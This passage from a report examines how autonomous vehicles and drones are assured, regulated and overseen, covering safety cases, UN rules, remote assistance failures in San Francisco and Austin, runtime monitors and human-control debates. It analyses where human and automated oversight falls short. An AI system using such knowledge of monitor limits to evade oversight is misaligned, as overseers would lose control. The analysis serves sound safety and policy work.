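6. Look for hazardous failures that the design itself introduces. If the cameras and lidar share a power supply, one fault can blind both.
7. Plan for operation outside the intended context. The car must recognise when fog has taken it beyond its limits, and have a strategy for keeping the risk low.
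8. Verify the system, after justifying the choice of tests and analyses.

Stage 2 compares the real situation with what the system believes. When a robot moves along a corridor, for example, an object may be present or absent, the robot may believe either, and it can carry on, slow down, steer round or stop, which makes 16 combinations. The worst is when an object is present but the robot believes it is absent and carries on at full speed. False alarms can be dangerous too, since a car that stops at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there may be hit from behind.

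This analysis would have flagged the Cruise robotaxi's decision to pull over with an undetected person under the car, but only if somebody had listed that situation. The number of combinations also grows quickly, reaching about four million with ten yes-or-no facts and the same four actions.

Version 1.1 of SACE appeared in July 2026, four years after the first version. It renames the stage 8 documents, revises their descriptions, and updates that stage's template argument, with only minor changes elsewhere. Driving models progressed rapidly in those years, but most of SACE stayed the same, probably because it depends little on any particular technology.

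The guidance covers only activities before deployment, so it excludes monitoring in service. It also excludes the extra risks of several systems working together, and it takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. A developer can therefore follow all eight stages without showing why the accepted level of risk is low enough.

For components built with machine learning, Hawkins and colleagues refer developers to a companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems). Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The AERoS process for swarms adapts these stages. For the night-time car, a developer using AMLAS would have to show that the training data contained enough people in dark clothes at 30 m, and that the detector was tested on images not used in training. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products,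 lists the topics a safety case should address without prescribing a design or a pass mark.

### Two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems, with the same technical requirements but different legal effects. They apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within an operational design domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the legal difference:

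| | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Parties include | United States, China, Canada | EU, Japan, South Korea |
| Effect | A template that each country decides whether to adopt | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise one another's approvals |
| Date | Established 24 June 2026, with no legal force until a country adopts it | In force about 30 January 2027 at the earliest |

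The formal notice for Regulation 185, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation counts as adopted when that period ends and enters into force the same day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, which cannot be right for Regulation 185.

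Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for the Global Technical Regulation, and three abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The vote did not change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and to give written reasons if it cannot. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

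### What a manufacturer has to show

Both instruments require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, meaning company-wide processes for handling safety from development to use on the road. Internal and external auditors check these processes periodically. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case for the vehicle itself, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and show how far its simulations can be trusted.

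The authorities can run their own confirmatory tests. Draft guidance from April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would let them choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its boundary or beyond it. Guidance on user tests would require participants who resemble the people likely to use the system, so a company could not use only its own engineers.

After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. Each vehicle carries a recorder for this purpose. The reports are meant to feed back into the list of hazards. This feedback addresses a stage that SACE leaves out.

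The manufacturer must demonstrate that the system is free from "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech describes the standard as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Neither phrase specifies a numerical threshold. Sidley quotes a requirement from the draft that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", so the result depends on who caused the crash, as it does under RSS. The comparison with a careful driver depends on how the assessor imagines that driver, as Xiao and colleagues showed with simulated crashes.

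### Remote help and learning after approval

The working group that drafted the rules listed remote assistance among the subjects the first versions do not cover. However, the draft guidance would allow a manufacturer to use remote intervention to follow a police officer's instructions. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests possible new requirements for how a vehicle should behave when expected remote help does not arrive.

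Regulators also haven't settled how to treat learning after approval. In 2022 the working party thought a new version of AI software should need approval if it affects the vehicle's type approval, and a carmakers' representative agreed (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022)). A car that learned continuously would keep producing new versions, so in practice this view allows only software that stops learning before release. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed instead auditing how a company manages its data, training and changes, which would avoid a fresh approval for each updated model. Regulators would then rely on the company's process to catch a bad release.

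Japan has asked the group to consider specific requirements for systems that use one large model for the whole driving task, because investigators may be unable to trace why such a model caused a crash. Yet the draft guidance would require a root cause analysis of any collision during testing. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026) reports a similar problem in Europe, where driver-assistance systems built on a single model cannot fully meet the existing rules. Their makers have to apply for an exemption for new technology.

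Even the definition of a road user is still open. The organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

### Self-certification and exemption

The EU requires type approval, in which an authority assesses a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Its existing regulation for fully automated vehicles combines tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk (European Union). In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate afterwards.

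Those standards were written for cars with drivers. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, yet Tesla certified that the car met them and did not ask for an exemption. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHTSA is examining the process and data behind that certification for up to 1,000 cars. Amazon's Zoox, whose robotaxi also lacks a steering wheel, petitioned for an exemption, and in July 2026 NHTSA approved a limited commercial service.

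Stan points out that self-certification is the normal American procedure, not a shortcut Tesla invented. The dispute is whether a company can use it for a car that lacks controls the standards specify. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only a computer can drive, which may settle part of the question for future cars.

Neither procedure establishes that the software drives well, because a car can have every mirror and pedal the standards require and still fail to detect a pedestrian. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force, although states can impose their own conditions, as California did with Cruise. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and remote assistance, but the comment period alone runs until July 2027.

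### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Aviation authorities tend to approve a particular operation as well as the machine. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight, and considers waivers case by case. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. Operators would need a permit for lower-risk flights and a certificate, with closer FAA supervision, for larger or riskier operations.

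The EU sorts drone flights into three categories: open, specific and certified. Flights in the open category need no prior authorisation but must normally stay within sight. Most flights beyond sight fall into the specific category, where the operator can declare that a flight fits a published standard scenario or submit a risk assessment to the national aviation authority. The usual assessment method, SORA, combines the danger to people on the ground with the danger to other aircraft and assigns the operation one of six levels. Higher levels require stronger evidence, so a delivery drone may need much stronger evidence to fly over a city than over fields.

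### Whether an argument can replace a test

Supporters of safety cases argue that no fixed test can cover an open environment. If a street scene had only ten features with five possible values each, there would be nearly ten million scenes to test. Hawkins and colleagues consider it impossible to list every scenario on an urban street. Developers may also train their systems to pass a published test. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) adds that suppliers can meet the new rules without committing to one technical solution. CLEPA represents those suppliers, so it has an interest in flexible rules, but its point is sound when the technology changes every year.

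Critics object that the manufacturer chooses the claims and the evidence, and has an incentive to stop looking for problems once the argument seems complete. This happened with the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case that an independent adviser had supported. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case contained many errors and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A competent safety case would have exposed the fire hazard, so the review blamed the way people had carried out the method more than the method itself, but any company with a launch date faces the same pressures.

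Under Regulation 185, a weak review in one country could affect many others, because they recognise its approvals. Assessors may also lack clear instructions. A British paper from September 2026 identifies requirements in the regulation that have no specific assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Another paper considers approving the driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle model, but a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear who was legally responsible.

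Regulators can combine fixed tests with safety cases. A car that fails to brake for a dummy on a test track should not go on sale, however good its safety case, but passing that test is weak evidence that the car would brake for a child between parked cars. The EU already requires both tests and documentation. China told the UN working party that its national regulation builds on the draft but adds more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs). Minimum tests would catch an unsafe system that has a persuasive safety case, provided the manufacturer did not know the exact scenarios in advance.

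### Permission that widens with the evidence

In dynamic certification, the authority first grants a narrow permission and widens it as evidence from real use grows. A single decision before launch would have to be made with little of that evidence. Dynamic certification changes the permission itself over months or years, unlike conditional certificates, which adjust what a group of devices may do from moment to moment.

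Suppose an authority lets 50 robotaxis drive by day in one district, and will allow more cars once they have driven 0.8 million miles without an injury crash. Driving that far without one would show with 95% confidence that their injury crash rate is lower than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. At 200 miles a day each, they would need 80 days. If the cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about one chance in 400 of passing, and the authority could stop them after the first injury crash.

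This rule would also reject many safe cars. A fleet as safe as Waymo's would have a 42% chance of at least one injury crash over that distance. Allowing one crash in 1.26 million miles gives the same confidence, and that fleet would then pass 79% of the time. The authority also has to limit repeat attempts, because cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers, with a 5% chance of passing each time, have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

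The hardest step is widening the domain. Driving by day does little to test whether the cars detect pedestrians at night, so the evidence for night driving has to come from simulation, test tracks or cars with a safety driver. Dynamic certification therefore still needs a safety case at each step to justify applying evidence from one set of conditions to another.

Near misses could provide evidence sooner than crashes. The European Commission tested possible warning signs on a set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best one, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time. It would still raise many false alarms, because crashes are rare. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ended in a crash, even a measure that caught every crash and wrongly flagged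 only 1% of the rest would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each crash. Such measures may show that a fleet is getting worse, but they are poor evidence of how often it will injure people.

Permission also has to narrow when new evidence reveals a safety problem. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents, but an authority that relied on companies to restrict themselves would need to learn of such incidents within days, even when nobody had been hurt. Withdrawing permission also does not clear the roads when robotaxis stop all over a city at once, as they did in Wuhan. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers also prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs).

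## Human and machine oversight of running systems

Because a machine can injure someone in seconds and an authority may need days to withdraw its permit, a person or an automated system has to monitor the machine while it runs and be able to change what it does. An overseer needs information about what is happening, time to act on it, the competence to judge it, and the power to change the outcome. If any of these is missing, the others may be useless. For example, a robotaxi passenger may see a crash coming, and perhaps have a few seconds to act, but be unable to brake because the passenger has no brake pedal.

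### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee at the wheel to take over if the software failed. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

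At its approach speed of 45 mph, the car covered about 113 m in those 5.6 seconds. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 6 m/s² would have needed about 64 m to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The actual operator had the competence and the controls to do so, but she lacked information because she was not watching the road. An investigator quoted in Transport Topics counted 23 downward glances in the last three minutes.

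Uber had made the car unusually dependent on its human operator. By design, the software did not brake to reduce the severity of a crash it could no longer avoid, and left that to the operator. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that Uber contributed through weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators, and failure to address automation complacency, the loss of attention that sets in when a machine nearly always works. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

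In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB ranked the supervisor first. He considers a loss of vigilance inevitable because the car had completed the test route 72 times. The NTSB's findings partly support him, since the agency called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She could have put the phone away, but a company that employs many operators has to expect some of them to lapse. Suppose 100 test cars each drive 2,000 hours a year and need an operator to intervene once every 1,000 hours. If operators are attentive 95% of the time, they will miss about ten of the 200 interventions needed each year.

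Better software makes the operator's job harder because it leaves the operator with less to do. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, by Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, compares this job to work in the control rooms of nuclear and chemical plants, where staff struggle to stay alert through quiet periods and then have to intervene without recent practice. The paper warns engineers against answering every hazard by saying that the operator will prevent it. A safety case that relies on a person has to show how reliably that person will act, just as it would have to show how reliably a brake works.

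### Where each kind of overseer falls short

The safety driver is only one kind of overseer, and the others tend to fail in different ways:

| Role | Information | Time | Competence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | What the machine displays | Enough, if the machine can wait | Declines if approval becomes a habit | Full |
| Supervising from the driver's seat | Full view, if attentive | Seconds | Ordinary driving skill | Full |
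| Answering questions remotely | What the car sends | Enough for a parked car, unless there is a queue | Training, but perhaps no local knowledge | Advice only |
| Managing the whole fleet | Reports and request counts | Minutes | Experience of emergencies | Can suspend service |
| Absent | None | None | None | None |

Human approval is impractical for steering because a car adjusts its steering many times a second. Approval suits rare decisions that can wait, such as whether a robotaxi may move after a collision, as Koopman argued about the Cruise crash.

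### How remote assistance works

Most robotaxi companies rely on remote assistance. A typical request goes through these steps:

1. The car meets something its software cannot settle with enough confidence, and sends a question with a view of the scene.
2. The question reaches a free agent, or waits in a queue.
3. The agent answers or suggests what to do.
4. The software decides whether to follow the advice, and does the driving itself.
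5. If no usable answer arrives, the car waits or seeks a minimal risk condition, and the company may send someone to collect it.

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A specially trained American team deals with collisions and the police. After the Santa Monica crash, for example, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports.

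The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that seven American companies all refused to say how often their self-driving cars need remote help. Waymo's published figures do set an upper limit on the average time its agents could spend helping per ride. Seventy agents working round the clock supply about 706,000 minutes a week, and the fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents could spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each. That rules out continuous remote supervision, but it leaves enough time for agents to answer several short questions per ride.

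Markey's office also criticises the delay on the link, which Waymo puts at a median of 150 milliseconds one way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. The delay matters little while the car is stationary, because an agent needs far longer to understand the scene, but it matters more if the agent drives. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and a car at 10 mph travels 1.3 m in that time. Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph, but gave the senator no figures for delay. Some of Waymo's American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph, though Waymo said in February that they had never done so outside training (Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026)).

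A fairer criticism concerns the competence of Waymo's agents in the Philippines. They must hold a local driving licence but don't need an American one, so they may never have taken a test on the American traffic rules they advise about.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But from about 5 pm, requests arrived faster than agents could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

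Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) miscounted these stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis, nearly twice the number in the area. Waymo says ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Even if all of them had been at dark signals, the cars would have made about one long stop for every four signals they crossed. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

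A single car in the wrong place can do a lot of harm, even if these percentages look respectable. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, including 53 minutes on one call. They knew which cars were in the way but couldn't move them, and the people who could were not answering the phone. From 1 July 2026, state law requires companies like Waymo to ensure that first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, according to KQED.

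The backlog of requests does not explain everything, because firefighters found a Waymo in their way at the substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that, before Waymo explained the backlog, experts suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considered two other explanations: the cars might have been rejecting the advice they received, or the company might have been managing its queue badly. Waymo's account best fits the queue explanation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering questions in the order they arrive can then be a mistake, because an answer doesn't help a car that is stuck behind another.

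Smith argues that a car's level of automation depends on what it does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it qualifies as level 4, which means it needs no human to take over. If it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3, in which a person has to be ready to step in, may be more accurate.

### Ten agents and a hundred dark signals

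A small example shows how staff who are ample on a normal day can be overwhelmed. Suppose a company runs 300 cars. Each car sends an average of one question an hour, and each answer takes an agent one minute. That keeps five agents busy on average, so the company employs ten. If the questions arrive independently, a car has only a 4% chance of waiting for an agent, according to standard queueing theory. The average wait, including cars that don't wait, is less than half a second.

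Then the power fails in a district that contains 100 of the cars. Each of these cars meets a dark signal after every three minutes of driving and sends a question each time. If agents answered immediately, the cars would send 25 questions a minute, but ten agents can answer only ten. Even if the other 200 cars send no questions, each car in the district gets an answer only once every ten minutes. It drives for three of those minutes, waits for six, and gets help for one. At any moment, about 70 of the 100 cars are stopped at a junction.

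The questions are not independent, because a shared cause produces them all at once, as in the common-cause failures of solar inverters. The company would need about 25 agents to keep up, and most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of questions works better. If the cars asked at only one dark signal in ten, they would send about three questions a minute, which the original ten agents could handle.

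Waymo has done something similar. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), Waymo also told a city hearing that it had introduced a triage system. These measures are meant for another blackout, and marking the region would not be enough if an earthquake also damaged roads and cut off communications. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argue that companies whose fleets pass a certain size should need further permission, and should have to show that they can handle large-scale failures to get it. Waymo's example supports their argument, because the number of requests in an emergency grows with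 the number of cars in the affected area.

### A wrong answer in Austin

In San Francisco the agents had too little time, but in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an agent gave a wrong answer. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it, though some news reports put the car behind the bus. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", an agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

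The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer. Markey's office suggests that a slow connection or the lack of an American licence may have played a part, but neither looks likely. The agent worked in Michigan, and the bus still had its arms out when the car set off, so even a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them. A poor camera angle or a hurried glance seems at least as plausible.

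The car's response to the answer is easier to criticise. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but here the car had stopped correctly and then moved again after a single word from a person. Designers could let an agent make a car more cautious at any time but not release it while its own sensors detect a stop arm. Cars would then stay stuck behind false detections. A second agent could check the answer in such cases, though both might misread the same unclear picture.

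Waymo recalled its school-bus software and said the recall had reached every affected car by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether that remedy worked (International Business Times, *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem*, 2026). It covers 2,895 cars. Austin's school district has recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, and most of the incidents happened after the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

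Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to have recorded the violation.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Software can watch a machine without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people. Unlike a safety filter, a runtime monitor only signals that something is wrong, so engineers also have to decide what should happen next.

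One kind of monitor checks for inputs unlike a neural network's training data. It may score each input by the network's confidence, or by comparing the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on training images. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. With a stricter threshold, the monitor catches more unfamiliar objects but also flags more ordinary ones.

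*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) tested monitors on road scenes containing objects, such as animals, that the networks had not learned to recognise. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it missed 5% of the pixels in these objects. A monitor based on the network's confidence then wrongly flagged 72% of the ordinary pixels. The best method in the original comparison, which retrained the network to have low confidence on unknown objects, wrongly flagged 15%. Later methods have reduced this error rate to a few per cent on the same test.

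Wrongly flagging a few per cent of pixels is still a lot if every alarm goes to a person. Suppose a monitor in each car checks the scene ten times a second, and each alarm sends a human agent a question that takes 30 seconds to answer. Seventy agents could answer 8,400 questions an hour, or 2.8 for each of 3,000 cars. To stay within that limit, each monitor could raise no more than one false alarm in about 13,000 checks, even if the cars had no other questions. Developers can ignore alarms that last only a frame or two, or let the car slow down by itself and send a question only if the alarm persists. Both reduce the load on the agents, but ignoring brief alarms also delays the response to a real object.

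Such a monitor would not have helped in Austin, where the school buses were familiar objects. It also doesn't measure whether an unfamiliar object matters, so a sofa on the pavement may get the same score as one in the lane.

### Cross-checks, halts and recorders

A monitor can check sensors against one another. If the lidar detects something solid 20 m ahead and the camera network detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down before working out which. A monitor can also compare the software's conclusions over time. In Tempe, the software kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. A simple rule could have slowed the car for any object near its path whose classification kept changing, without having to identify the object.

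Other monitors track the whole fleet and may reveal a problem that no single car can detect. Suppose the cars normally send a total of five questions about dark signals every ten minutes. If an alert is set to go off at 15 questions in ten minutes, chance alone will trigger it about once a month. In the blackout example, where 100 cars start sending a total of 25 questions a minute, the alert would go off in under 40 seconds, warning staff before the queue grew very long.

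Operators could halt the fleet, but that would not necessarily clear the roads. San Francisco received most of its reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A car told to pull over needs a free space at the kerb, a way to reach it, and a working connection to receive the order. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the car should do if it receives no signal.

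The new UN rules for automated vehicles require incident recorders, which provide oversight after the event. Investigators can't undo a crash, but they have plenty of time to study it and may prevent the next one. The NTSB used Uber's recordings to establish when the software detected the pedestrian and where the operator was looking. In Austin, cameras on the school bus recorded the passing cars. For remote assistance, a useful record would include the question, the answer and the picture the agent saw. Without the picture, investigators couldn't tell a careless answer from a reasonable one based on a bad view.

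### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons and is now also used in discussions of cars. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the *tracing* condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using it who understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

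Under this definition, control doesn't require a person in the vehicle. A robotaxi with nobody inside could meet both conditions if it reliably stopped for children and if identifiable people at the company understood its limits and took responsibility for them. Uber's car met neither condition, even though a person was in the driver's seat. It did not respond to a pedestrian in its path, and the person nominally in control was poorly placed to compensate for that failure.

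In Austin, the car at first tracked the right reason by stopping for the bus, but stopped tracking it when it drove on. Tracing leads both to the agent who said "No" and to whoever decided that one answer should be enough to let the car proceed.

The main objection is that a nominal human overseer may do little except absorb blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they shield the company and its technology from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash. Alexander and colleagues accept that a single responsible operator is often legally and politically convenient, but they also warn that this leads towards "one operator, one site of blame". After the Tempe crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and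 received three years' probation.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their definition already rules out such arrangements, because a person who doesn't understand the system cannot satisfy the tracing condition. This answers the objection well in principle, but the definition doesn't specify how well a machine must track reasons or how much its overseer must understand, so a company could claim to meet it on weak evidence. Whether the overseer had the information, time, competence and power to prevent a particular harm is a cruder test, but an investigator can check it.

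### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

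These articles cover information, competence and power, but nothing specific about time, although an override that comes too late is hardly effective. The stop function also depends on the existence of a safe state, which is doubtful for a car at a dark junction with an ambulance behind it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

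Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to most robotaxis. The Act leaves vehicles that need type approval, and drones covered by EU aviation law, to their own legislation. The European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. By contrast, the Act's high-risk list includes AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, so Article 14 could apply to software that controls a city's traffic lights.

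### Armed drones

The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover armed drones. In the United States, the main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, which requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each strike, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so much of the human judgement may come long before a drone selects a target. No treaty deals specifically with such weapons. UN talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot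 hold a machine accountable’*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the final agreement, which leaves open whether any future rules would be legally binding.
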